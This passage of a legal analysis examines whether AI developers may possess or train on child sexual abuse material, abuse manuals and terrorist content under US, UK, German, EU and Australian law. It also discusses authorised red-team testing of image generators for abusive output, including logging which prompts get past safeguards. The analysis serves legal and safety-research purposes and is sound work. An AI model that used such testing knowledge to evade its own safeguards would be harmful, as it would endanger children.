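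A developer who copies an image from a web crawl would still be keeping a record of the child's abuse and duplicating it, even if doing so pays no abuser and so creates no market. Pfefferkorn also suggests that if people began trading CSAM as training data, the demand could become an incentive to produce it.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a 1996 extension of the federal ban to images that merely appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The government argued that offenders could use these images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, and that they sustained the market for real CSAM. It also argued that defendants would escape conviction by claiming that real photographs were artificial. The Court rejected all four arguments. Making a purely virtual image abuses no child, and the government had shown only a remote connection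 between such images and later crimes. The justices also reasoned that few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if artificial pictures sold just as well.

Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", which is still in the definition. Pfefferkorn doubts that the change makes much difference, and when she wrote in 2024 she had found no ruling on whether it is constitutional. Congress also created a separate offence covering obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist, and prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under it.

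According to The Independent, court documents described more than 13,000 AI-generated images on Anderegg's devices, many of them depicting child sexual abuse. The district court dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the appeals court upheld that decision in August 2026. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed them too. They also rejected the suggestion that *Stanley* protected only obscene images of adults, because that ruling depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

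The government then repeated the arguments that had failed in *Free Speech Coalition*. The appeals court had misgivings about applying that 2002 ruling to modern image generators, but considered itself bound by it. The Supreme Court had left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger link between virtual images and abuse. Lee and his colleagues found that the government had not shown one, and they found the research inconclusive themselves. In a separate opinion, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Court to clarify the law.

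A right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to obtain it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a free-speech challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children.

The American position on keeping images at home now looks like this:

| Image | Can the government ban possession? | How firm is the answer? |
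|---|---|---|
| CSAM showing a real child | Yes | Settled by *Osborne* |
| Virtual image, not obscene | No | Settled by *Free Speech Coalition*, but the 2003 wording awaits a test |
| Virtual image, obscene | No | Decided in *Anderegg*, which binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin |
| Innocent picture of a real child, altered to look sexual | Unclear if nobody shares it | Most appeals courts to rule on such images deny them protection |
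| Sexual image of a child from an AI model trained on CSAM | Probably | Pfefferkorn's argument, not a ruling |

The last row matters most for deliberately including such material. Pfefferkorn argues that a sexual image of a child "involves the use of" real minors if the generator learned from photographs of their abuse. The constitutional reasoning in *Ferber* would then apply even if the output showed no recognisable person. A developer who added CSAM to a generator's training data could therefore change the legal status of images its users made later. Pfefferkorn leaves open how the law should treat harmless pictures from the same model.

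These cases also make it risky to train a detector on artificial CSAM instead of real images. Pfefferkorn expects most sexually explicit depictions of children to count as obscene, and the charge against Anderegg for producing such images survived. A developer could argue that a research dataset has serious scientific value and is therefore not obscene, but would be testing that argument in a criminal trial. A developer also cannot safely assume that suspicious images in a crawl are artificial. Prosecutors must prove that a real child was involved, but defendants who merely point out that computers can make realistic pictures have usually failed to create reasonable doubt.

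### Text that is a crime to hold

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. The offence concerns instructions, so an ordinary news report or a survivor's memoir would not normally fall within it.

Section 75 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the offence to guidance on creating child sexual abuse images, which would include a tutorial on retraining an image generator to produce them. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years. The 2015 offence is in force, but in late August 2026 the UK government's legislation website still marked both new sections as prospective, meaning not yet in effect.

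The Scottish provision has three defences, which closely follow those in the 2015 Act. Defendants can prove that they had a legitimate reason for possessing the item, that they had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The second defence would suit a developer who had not noticed such a manual in its crawl. It would stop helping once a filter had identified the document, because the developer would then have reason to suspect its contents. A developer who deliberately kept the manual would have to prove a legitimate reason for having it. Training a classifier to catch similar manuals is a plausible reason, particularly if the developer works with the police or a child-protection organisation and restricts access to the text, but the Act does not specify whether it is enough. Putting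 the manual into a chatbot's general pretraining data would be harder to justify, especially if a refusal dialogue or a rewritten passage would teach the model the same thing.

An American language-model company could reasonably conclude that the federal CSAM offence does not cover its dataset, but still expose its British staff to prosecution by copying the dataset to an office in London.

### Links and files

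Developers usually handle an image in several forms, and possession law applies more clearly to some than to others. A developer may begin with a list of web addresses, download the pictures, compute fingerprints or numerical summaries of them, and then train a model.

LAION-5B is a dataset of links, including some to known CSAM. Pfefferkorn concludes that not everyone who downloaded it is guilty under current law, because a link gives only the address of an image, which must still be fetched from another computer. This is a legal scholar's reading, not a court ruling, but it fits the wording of the possession offence.

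Links can still lead to liability in other ways. Since 2008, section 2252A has made it a crime to knowingly access CSAM with intent to view it, even without saving it. The section also forbids advertising or promoting material as CSAM, so publishing a list of links described as CSAM could be an offence. Links in a training set are meant to be followed, and a developer who runs the download knowing what a link leads to then has the material itself.

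A stored image file is the clearest case. The federal definition covers undeveloped film and computer data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so a file is covered even though it is only a series of numbers until software displays it. Compressing the image or packing it into an archive would not change this, and encrypting it probably would not either if the holder had the key.

Some developers stream images into a training run without saving them permanently, but this is unlikely to avoid the law. In 2008, Congress amended the definition to include image data sent by any means, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". A developer could dispute whether holding an image in memory for a few seconds amounts to possession, but knowingly receiving it is a crime either way, and prosecutors would not have to show that a person looked at it.

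### Hashes and embeddings

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. In *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin described how Microsoft and Google use hash matching to find suspected CSAM on their platforms.

The case that hashes are lawful to possess is strong. An ordinary cryptographic hash has the same short length whatever the size of the original file, and nobody can reconstruct the original from it. It is therefore not data "capable of conversion" in any practical sense. The court in *Braun* treated hash matching as a normal detection method, but the case was about a police search, not whether holding the hashes was illegal.

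Perceptual hashes are slightly less straightforward because they preserve some information about a picture's appearance. Programs compute them from the picture's visual pattern so that resized or lightly edited copies still match. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a neural network to produce rough thumbnails of ordinary photographs from hashes made by PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool. A prosecutor could in theory argue that such a hash is convertible into an image. But charging the holders of hash lists would undermine one of the main methods of finding CSAM, so the argument is more useful as a reason to store perceptual hashes securely.

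An embedding usually contains much more information than a hash. Its numbers record features of a picture, such as the objects in it and their arrangement. How much of the picture someone could recover depends on the model that made the embedding. Someone could recover very little from an embedding that records only whether a picture contains a child and nudity. An embedding designed so that a second model can redraw the picture is closer to a compressed file.

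The federal definition does not specify how accurate a conversion must be, or whether it matters that the holder lacks the software to do it. No ruling has settled this, but on the most natural reading the definition covers an embedding that yields a recognisable version of the original, and not one that yields only a vague scene of the same general type.

Kale and colleagues report that American platforms train detectors on embeddings, which suggests that at least some companies consider this lawful. But computing an embedding requires having the image, so an outside developer who downloads CSAM, extracts the embeddings and deletes the originals still commits the possession offence. Only a body already permitted to hold the images can lawfully do the extraction.

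### Trained model weights

The hardest of these questions is whether a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, are themselves illegal to possess if the model was trained on CSAM. Federal law covers data "capable of conversion into a visual image," a phrase Congress wrote in 1996, long before current image generators existed.

A prosecutor could make a simple case that the wording covers model weights. Weights are data stored on a computer, and with suitable software and a prompt they produce pictures. An ordinary image file also needs software before anyone can see it.

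The weakness of this argument is that an image file holds one particular picture, while a generator can produce an almost unlimited number of new ones, and the user's prompt helps determine what appears. If the ability to produce CSAM were enough, many general-purpose image models could be contraband, including ones whose developers had removed every abusive image from the training data. Courts usually avoid reading criminal statutes so broadly, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to make possessing such a model a felony.

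Pfefferkorn takes the narrower view, identifying an "apparent gap" in American law, which does not cover possessing or sharing models trained on photographs of real abuse. Her example is a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image generator to a particular subject or style. Offenders can train one to generate new pictures of a known victim, but the file contains no pictures. She suggests that Congress could fill this gap by creating an offence aimed at such tools, with protection for people who did not know how the tools were trained.

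A more limited argument rests on memorisation. Image generators, like language models, sometimes reproduce a training example almost exactly. If a short prompt reliably made a model return a known photograph of abuse, the weights would function much like a compressed file, and a court could reasonably find that they contained the photograph.

Two copyright rulings in November 2025 addressed a similar question. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of photographs used to train it. Training on the photographs had altered the model's weights, but the finished model did not store the photographs.

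A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result for song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made OpenAI's models repeat large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their presence in the weights counted as a reproduction under copyright law, even though nobody could identify which weights stored a particular line.

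The rulings take different views of what a model contains, but the evidence also differed. In the Munich case the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the London judge found that the model before her did not store the photographs. Applied to CSAM, the London approach would favour someone who possessed a model that had only learned general features from abusive images, while the Munich approach would favour a prosecutor who could show that the model had memorised a particular image.

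Neither ruling would bind a criminal court in the United States, and copyright is an imperfect guide because a copyright owner can win without proving that the defendant knew about the copy, while a prosecutor under section 2252A must prove knowledge. A developer who deliberately included CSAM would know that it was in the training data, but perhaps not that the model had memorised it. To check, the developer would have to try to generate the image, which American law also forbids.

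The British offence of possessing guidance raises the same problem for language models. The Scottish provision defines an "item" as anything in which information of any description is recorded. A model that recited an abuse manual on request might fit that definition, at least if courts followed the Munich reasoning. A developer who had deliberately included the manual in the training data would have difficulty claiming that they hadn't expected the model to reproduce it.

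Britain's new offence for image generators avoids most of this argument, because it depends on what someone made or adapted the generator to do. Prosecutors would not need to show that the generator contained abuse images. The offence covers "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include weights. The maximum sentence is five years, and people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they possessed have a defence. Once the offence is in force, a detector trained on CSAM should not be covered, because nobody made it to create images. A generator that a safety team had adapted to produce CSAM for testing would probably be covered, unless the team had a specific defence.

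### Liability for what users generate

Even if a model's weights are lawful to possess, its provider may be responsible for what people do with them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines this possibility under German law. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars independently analysed scenarios in which a user generates realistic CSAM, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They concluded that the user would be the main offender and that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the person responsible at a company would normally be its legal representative, not its engineers.

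Liability would depend on intent, which can include knowingly accepting the risk that users will generate CSAM. A provider is unlikely to have this intent if its safeguards are state-of-the-art, but it might if they are weak or missing. Terms of use that forbid CSAM give no protection, and a prosecutor could use them as evidence that the provider had foreseen the risk.

The safeguards must be up to date when the user gains access to the model. For an open-weight model, that is when the user downloads it, which may be years after release. For a hosted service, the test applies again at every request, but the provider can keep improving its filters. If another company modifies a model before release, liability shifts mainly to that company, although Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not rule out charges against the original developer. Hosting the model abroad may not prevent prosecution, because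 German law applies to some CSAM offences committed entirely outside the country.

This is an interpretation of German law, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending case against an AI provider. They cite the early internet as a warning. In 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached CSAM through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but German providers did not get clear legal protection until 2007.

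Under the same analysis, deliberately including CSAM in training data is legally risky for anyone releasing an image generator. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues count removing it among the basic safeguards. A developer who knowingly left it in would find it hard to claim state-of-the-art protection, and that decision would be evidence that they accepted the risk of the model producing more.

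## Legal permissions tied to a safety purpose

A developer who wants to keep CSAM for a safety reason needs an exception to the possession offences. The United States and Britain have a few, and reformers have proposed more. Most of them cover finding CSAM, reporting it or testing whether a model can produce it, and none clearly lets an ordinary AI company train a model on it.

### What American platforms may preserve

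American online platforms must report CSAM to NCMEC through the CyberTipline once they know about it. Congress also requires platforms to preserve what they report as evidence for the police, and protects them from prosecution for keeping it.

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, requires platforms to preserve the contents of a report for one year, up from 90 days. It also lets them keep the contents longer to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation, with no upper limit on this voluntary period. Since May 2025, platforms have had to store preserved material in line with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

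Section 2258B of the federal criminal code protects providers from civil claims and criminal charges, in federal and state courts, that arise from their reporting and preservation responsibilities. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with malice or recklessness, or acts for a purpose unrelated to its functions under the reporting laws. It must also give as few employees as possible access to the images, and permanently destroy an image if the police ask it to.

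### Whether a platform may train on preserved images

Suppose a social network has reported 50,000 abuse images and preserved them. Its engineers want to train a classifier on them that can recognise new abuse images. Their argument that the law allows this would need five premises:

1. The company is a "provider" under the reporting laws.
2. The images come from reports that it has made.
3. It is keeping them to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation.
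4. Permission to keep images for that purpose includes permission to train on them.
5. The liability shield covers the training.

The social network is clearly a provider, because the term covers electronic communication services and remote computing services, such as email and cloud storage. An AI company that runs a public chatbot probably qualifies too. A laboratory that only crawls the web and trains models may not, because it offers the public no such service. It can still send reports to NCMEC, but Congress gave the right to preserve images and the liability shield to providers.

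The images must also come from the company's own reports, not from a special collection or another company. The company can't set images aside for its engineers without reporting them. The REPORT Act raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. The maximums for later failures are $1 million and $850,000, respectively.

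The engineers have a good case that their work serves a safety purpose, because a classifier that catches new images before they spread would directly reduce online exploitation. The case would be much weaker if they wanted to train an image generator on the same files, since there is no good evidence that this makes a generator safer.

The argument is weakest where it moves from keeping images to training on them. In ordinary English, preserving something means keeping it as it is, whereas training involves copying the images, running them repeatedly through a model and producing something new. The preservation rules also require providers to limit employees' access to what is necessary for complying with those rules, and an engineer building a classifier needs access for a different reason.

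The engineers could reply that storing an image without using it does nothing to reduce exploitation, so Congress must have expected companies to use the images they kept voluntarily. But the voluntary option would make sense even without training, because police investigations can last more than a year and a company might want to compute new hashes when its matching software improves. Computing a hash is still a use of the image, though, so a court that allowed it would need a reason not to allow training as well. The most likely reason is that training requires more access to the images. Software can compute a hash once and leave the image in secure storage, while developing a classifier usually requires working with the data many times.

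It is also doubtful that the shield would cover the training. Compulsory preservation is plainly one of a provider's responsibilities, and Congress presumably meant to protect voluntary preservation too, although it is less clearly a responsibility. The company could argue that training a detector is related to reporting, because it can't report what it doesn't find. However, federal law does not require providers to search for CSAM, so detection is not a responsibility under the reporting laws. The REPORT Act changed the heading of section 2258B to mention the "storage, and handling" of images, which helps the company a little, but courts give headings less weight than the statute's text.

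The platforms that train detectors on embeddings, as Kale and colleagues describe, may be relying on a generous reading of these rules. No court appears to have approved or rejected that reading. A large platform that reports promptly and works closely with NCMEC probably faces a small risk of prosecution.

The REPORT Act also protects vendors that NCMEC hires and designates to support its work. Vendors must encrypt the images in storage and in transfer, minimise the number of employees who can access them, and undergo an independent cybersecurity audit every year. They lose their protection if they are merely negligent, a stricter rule than the one for providers. A vendor could perhaps train a classifier for NCMEC's own use. If it then put the classifier into its own products, a prosecutor could argue that it had acted for an unrelated purpose. Congress set detailed rules for securing the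 images but none for training on them, which is some evidence that it did not have training in mind.

Nothing in the REPORT Act lets a provider generate CSAM to test a model.

### Britain's image-generator offence

The image-generator offence is in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the Home Office said Britain would be the first country to ban AI tools designed to create CSAM. Section 72 was not yet in force in the text the UK government had online in late August 2026. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026), ministers will set its start date by regulations.

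A safety team that adapted an image model to produce artificial training data for a detector would need a defence. If a company committed the offence, any director or manager who consented to it would be guilty too. The offence also covers what British companies do overseas.

The Act has three defences for people who act for a protective purpose:

| Who can use the defence | What they must prove |
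|---|---|
| Anyone | They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings |
| Members of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the intelligence agencies | They acted for one of their agency's functions |
| Ofcom, the online safety regulator, and people assisting it | They acted for Ofcom's online safety functions |

The crime-prevention defence is available to companies as well as the police, and neither needs permission in advance. The safety team could argue that it adapted the model to build a detector that prevents crime. But it would have to prove this after a prosecutor had charged it, which makes the defence a risky basis for a research project.

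The defence also covers only the generator charge. Each realistic abuse image the generator produced could lead to a separate charge under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The equivalent defence in that Act is narrower, because defendants must prove that making the image was *necessary* to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A team would struggle to prove this if lawful images would have served nearly as well, or if a hotline could have trained the detector instead.

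British courts treat downloading or copying an abuse image as "making" it, so a developer who copied real photographs into a training set would face the same test. The inclusion argument's premise that the images are necessary is therefore partly a legal requirement in Britain, and a developer who cannot show that they were needed may also be breaking the law.

### The testing defence

Section 111 of the Act lets ministers create the separate testing defence by regulations, and section 112 lists the offences to which it can apply. The list for England and Wales has 12 entries, including making and possessing abuse images, possessing a generator for such images, extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults. It also includes possessing an abuse manual, so the regulations could cover tests of whether a chatbot will write one. Terrorism offences are not on the list.

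Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect no one until ministers have made regulations and then authorised particular testers. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have published any regulations under section 111. Unless another defence applies, a company that produces an abuse image during a test therefore still faces the legal risk that Hanson described when he proposed the change.

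The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) describes how the Home Office expected the system to work. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office regards the choice of testers and their conditions as technical matters that may need to change quickly. Ministers will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to cover their costs, and authorise civil servants as well as outside organisations. The regulations can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to breach the conditions.

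The conditions are not yet known. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported plans for an expert group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support testers' wellbeing.

### Training on what a test produced

Section 111 defines testing by its purpose. The tester must be trying to find out whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can create it. The definition also covers activities "in connection with" such a test.

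Suppose ministers authorise a developer to test an image model before release. The developer runs 10,000 prompts and obtains 40 illegal images. It wants to train a safety classifier on those images so that the finished product can block similar ones.

The developer could argue that this training is connected with the test, because a test would be of little use if the developer could not act on the result. The Home Office memorandum says that developers cannot currently check whether their safeguards work, and it lists making future AI tools safer as one reason for the new power.

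But the developer already knows the model can produce illegal images, and will learn nothing more about that by training a classifier on them. Running the test again with the classifier in place would fit the definition, but building the classifier is product development. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson described the defence as one for authorised people to "test and investigate" technologies, which also points to the narrower reading.

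The clause's history leaves some doubt about whether ministers can let testers store images. An earlier version would have let ministers authorise "the retention of information" in connection with tests, but the final version drops those words. The omission may not matter much, because the Home Office described the new power as wider than the old one. Ministers could reasonably let testers keep images long enough to confirm a result or compare two versions of a model. Letting them build up a training set over many tests would be a much larger step, and a court might find that it went beyond what Parliament had authorised.

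The developer can still learn a lot from the test without training on the images. It can record which prompts succeeded, how often, and which safeguards they got past, then use those records to block requests or teach the model to refuse them. It would lose the images, but forty are too few to train a very good classifier, and it would keep most of what it needs to fix the generator.

The testing defence does not help anyone train detectors on CSAM. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom has finalised rules that would require large platforms to look for CSAM in public posts, including images nobody has seen or fingerprinted before. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Hash matching cannot detect new images, so platforms will need classifiers or something similar. A platform would have to buy such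 a tool from a body with legal access to CSAM, or use one trained on lawful material.

A British authorisation would not protect a company from American law either. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines the divide between the two countries' laws on AI-generated abuse images. If a company's tester in London sent the 40 images to colleagues in California, those colleagues could commit a federal offence by receiving them, even though the British authorities had approved the test.

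### American proposals for a safe harbour

The United States has no federal equivalent of the testing defence. Pfefferkorn, of Stanford University, has argued for a federal safe harbour that would let AI companies test their models for CSAM without risking prosecution. Arkansas's law on AI-generated CSAM already has an exception for testing, but it protects testers only from charges under that state's law. A company that relied on it could still face federal prosecution, or charges in another state where it kept the images.

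Supporters of a safe harbour compare it with the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. American law forbids people to access computers without authorisation, and researchers who looked for security flaws used to worry that prosecutors would charge them. The department told federal prosecutors not to charge people who test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make the technology safer.

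The comparison is helpful in one respect, because in both cases a law written for offenders also discourages people trying to stop them. The Justice Department could adopt a similar policy for CSAM tests without waiting for Congress.

However, such a policy would give testers only limited protection, because it would not bind state prosecutors and a later administration could withdraw it. Federal CSAM offences have no time limit, so a company that relied on the policy could in theory face charges decades later, a risk that only Congress can remove.

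A successful CSAM test produces the material that the law forbids, whereas a security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw without taking anyone's data. If the generator learned from photographs of real abuse, or if the output resembles a real child, the test may wrong that child again. A safe harbour for CSAM tests would therefore need rules on storing and destroying the results, which the security policy mostly leaves to the researcher's good faith.

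Depending on its wording, a safe harbour could also help developers who want to train on CSAM. The Justice Department's definition of security research includes correcting a flaw, whereas section 111 of the British Act mentions only testing and investigating. If Congress borrowed the Justice Department's wording, a developer could argue that training a classifier on illegal test results counts as correcting the model. Congress could prevent this argument by requiring testers to destroy the images.

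In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced S. 2381, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would require NIST to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets collected by web crawlers. NIST would have a year to write it, working with NCMEC and the Justice Department among others. The bill would protect AI developers and data collectors who follow the framework from lawsuits over that work.

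The bill would make it safer for developers to check their datasets for CSAM by protecting those that scan for it, remove it and report it. Without that protection, developers have a reason not to scan, because one that finds CSAM can no longer say it did not know the material was there.

The bill covers only detection, removal and reporting, so it would not protect a developer who kept the images for training. For example, a developer who moved them from a chatbot's training data into a folder for training a classifier would still be keeping them. The protection would also end if a developer committed gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Deliberately keeping reported images for an unauthorised purpose would probably count as misconduct.

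Even for developers who delete everything, S. 2381 would offer less protection than Section 2258B gives online platforms. The existing law bars any "civil claim or criminal charge", while the bill would bar a "cause of action", a term lawyers normally use for civil lawsuits. As introduced, the bill may therefore leave developers open to prosecution. It would also require the National Science Foundation to support research into better ways of detecting CSAM in datasets, but it contains no exception that would let those researchers hold the images.

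### Offenders who pose as testers

One objection to any of these permissions is that offenders would use them as an excuse. Someone caught with thousands of AI-generated abuse images could claim to have been testing a model's safeguards. If prosecutors had to disprove the claim, they might lose cases they would now win.

In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), British judges considered a similar claim from a university lecturer, who said he had kept abuse images for academic research. British law gives people with a "legitimate reason" a defence to possession, and the judges accepted that research could in principle be one. They said courts should treat such claims with scepticism and ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material, or a person with unhealthy interests using research as a pretence.

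The British testing defence answers the objection better because ministers must authorise testers beforehand, so an offender cannot invent an authorisation after being caught. A defence that depends only on good faith, like the American security policy, is easier to abuse. The Justice Department recognised this and warned that calling something security research does not protect people acting in bad faith.

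The fees and conditions of advance authorisation may deter independent researchers and small companies, and governments may approve only organisations they already know. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for CSAM, where the harm from a leak or a dishonest tester would be severe.

Authorisation also cannot exclude every bad actor, because someone inside an approved organisation may misuse their access. According to the Home Office memorandum, the regulations may include a new criminal offence for testers who seriously breach their safety conditions. Regular audits and rules against working alone would also help.

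Insiders pose a greater danger in training than in testing. A tester can look at a result, record it and delete the image within minutes, while someone training a classifier needs a large collection and may have to return to it for months as the model changes. A law that allowed training would therefore need to require stricter supervision than one that allowed testing, and there would be a stronger case for limiting permission to a few specialised bodies.

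### European law

European Union law leaves more room for research, at least in principle. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people who possess CSAM "without right". According to the preamble, this phrase lets countries allow a defence for conduct with, for example, a medical or scientific purpose. Developing a detector could qualify. But the directive doesn't require member states to create this defence, so a developer has to check the criminal law of each country where it stores the images.

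Germany has one of the clearer exceptions. Its ban on possessing CSAM does not apply to acts that exclusively serve a lawful state task, a task agreed with a competent public authority, or a professional duty. A company that trained a detector for the German police under a formal agreement would have a good argument that it was acting lawfully. If it also used the same images to improve its commercial products, the word "exclusively" would be a serious obstacle.

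The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated images. The IWF has since urged the EU to act, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Even if the new directive contains an explicit exception for safety work, developers normally won't be able to rely on it until national parliaments write it into their criminal codes.

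## Hateful and terrorist material

Most countries that ban hate speech punish people for spreading it, not for keeping a copy, so a developer can usually hold racist forum posts without special permission. Terrorist material is riskier, because Britain and Australia make it a crime to possess some of it. The table shows the general position for someone who holds a file and has no plan to publish it or use it in an attack:

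| Material | United States | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post inciting racial hatred | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Generally lawful |
| Terrorist propaganda without instructions | Lawful | Lawful | Usually lawful | Can be a crime |
| Manual for an attack | Usually lawful | Usually lawful | A crime without a reasonable excuse | Can be a crime |

### The United States and Germany

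An American company needs no research exception to keep racist posts or extremist propaganda. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general exception to the First Amendment for hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that governments may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Storing a file on a company's server does not meet that test. Americans who hold terrorist instructions risk prosecution if they communicate and coordinate with a designated foreign terrorist organisation, according to *What does Australian law say about possessing terrorist instructional material?*, a guide from the Australian research network AVERT. Copying a group's public posts would not normally amount to coordination, but asking the group for its archive might.

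Germany bans much more speech, but its main offences depend on what the holder intends to do with the material. In the government's English translation of the Criminal Code, published on Gesetze im Internet, section 130 makes it an offence to stock content that incites racial or religious hatred "in order to use it" for dissemination or to help someone else disseminate it. Section 86 makes it an offence to stock the propaganda of banned parties and terrorist organisations "for dissemination". Both offences carry up to three years in prison. A company that trains a classifier on such posts and keeps them on its own servers does not plan to disseminate them, so it does not need an exception.

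A developer would need an exemption to publish the dataset. Section 86(4) of the German Criminal Code exempts acts that serve purposes such as preventing unconstitutional activities or promoting "the arts or science, research or teaching". Section 130 applies the same exemption to its dissemination offences. Neither section requires the researcher to work for a university, so a company would have a good case if it shared labelled hate speech with other developers of detectors, but a weak one if its public chatbot denied the Holocaust, because answering customers is not research.

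The exemption also does not cover the central offence in section 130, inciting hatred in a way that could disturb the public peace. Section 131, on depictions that glorify or play down cruel violence, exempts only reporting on current or historical events. A developer who published a dataset of execution videos could therefore be at legal risk in Germany even if other researchers used it only to build detectors.

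The list of banned statements also keeps growing. In October 2022 the German parliament added an offence of denying or grossly playing down genocide and war crimes (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2022). In August 2026 the upper house, the Bundesrat, submitted a bill to criminalise denying Israel's right to exist (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Strafbewehrung der Leugnung des Existenzrechts des Staates Israel*, 2026). Anyone who hosts a public hate-speech dataset may therefore have to review it again when the law changes.

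### Possession offences in Britain and Australia

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, possess or view online information "likely to be useful to a person" committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the holder had a terrorist purpose. British courts have limited the offence to information that gives practical help, so it covers a bomb-making guide but not a speech that merely praises bombers. Possessing the speech can still be a crime under the *Terrorism Act 2006* if the holder intends to disseminate it.

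People who hold such information have a defence if they have "a reasonable excuse". Since 2019, the Act has listed "academic research" and journalism as examples. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors have to disprove it.

A company's laboratory might not count as academic, even if it publishes papers. But the examples in the Act are not exhaustive, so the company could argue that building a detector for terrorist manuals is a reasonable excuse in itself. No court appears to have ruled on this. The company would be safer working with a university or the police. As with abuse manuals, its excuse would be weaker if it were training a chatbot rather than a detector.

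Courts do not always accept good intentions as a defence. AVERT describes a London woman who went to prison in 2012 after downloading extremist material to find out what had motivated her brothers. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable. It rejected the excuse of a prisoner who had collected terrorist information to annoy his guards.

Universities prepare for this problem by documenting the excuse in advance. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* page strongly advises researchers to obtain ethics approval before they access terrorist material, and to keep the material in the university's secure storage. A company could do the same, but its approval would need to include annotators, because section 58 covers viewing a document online as well as keeping it.

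Australia's possession offence covers some propaganda as well as manuals. The *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment (Prohibited Hate Symbols and Other Measures) Act 2023* defines violent extremist material by three tests. The material must depict, teach or support serious violence. A reasonable person must also consider it intended to advance a political, religious or ideological cause, and intended to help or encourage people to take part in intimidating violence or join a group that does. News footage of an attack would normally fail the last test, but the attacker's own edited video might pass it.

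The offence applies to computer data that the holder obtained online, and carries up to five years in prison. Recklessness is enough for a conviction, so a developer who knows that a crawl of extremist forums probably contains such material can't rely on never having opened the files. Cutting a video into short clips may not help either, because a court can consider several items together where that is reasonable.

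The Australian research defence is broader than the British one. It covers conduct that is "necessary for, or of assistance in," scientific, medical, academic or historical research, as long as the conduct is "reasonable in the circumstances". A company does not have to show that it had no alternative, and "scientific" research can take place outside a university. An experiment testing whether a classifier can recognise recruitment videos should qualify. The defence is less certain once the company is selling the classifier and keeps the videos only to update it. If its customers use the classifier to meet legal duties, the company might then rely on another defence, for conduct "necessary for monitoring compliance with" a law.

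A 2026 Australian law also prohibits importing or exporting violent extremist material, prohibited hate material, and goods that contain either, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Albanese Government passes legislation to combat antisemitism, hate and extremism*. A developer who sends a hard drive of training data to Sydney would need to check this ban separately, because a defence to the possession offence does not necessarily apply to customs offences.

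### Publishing terrorist content in the European Union

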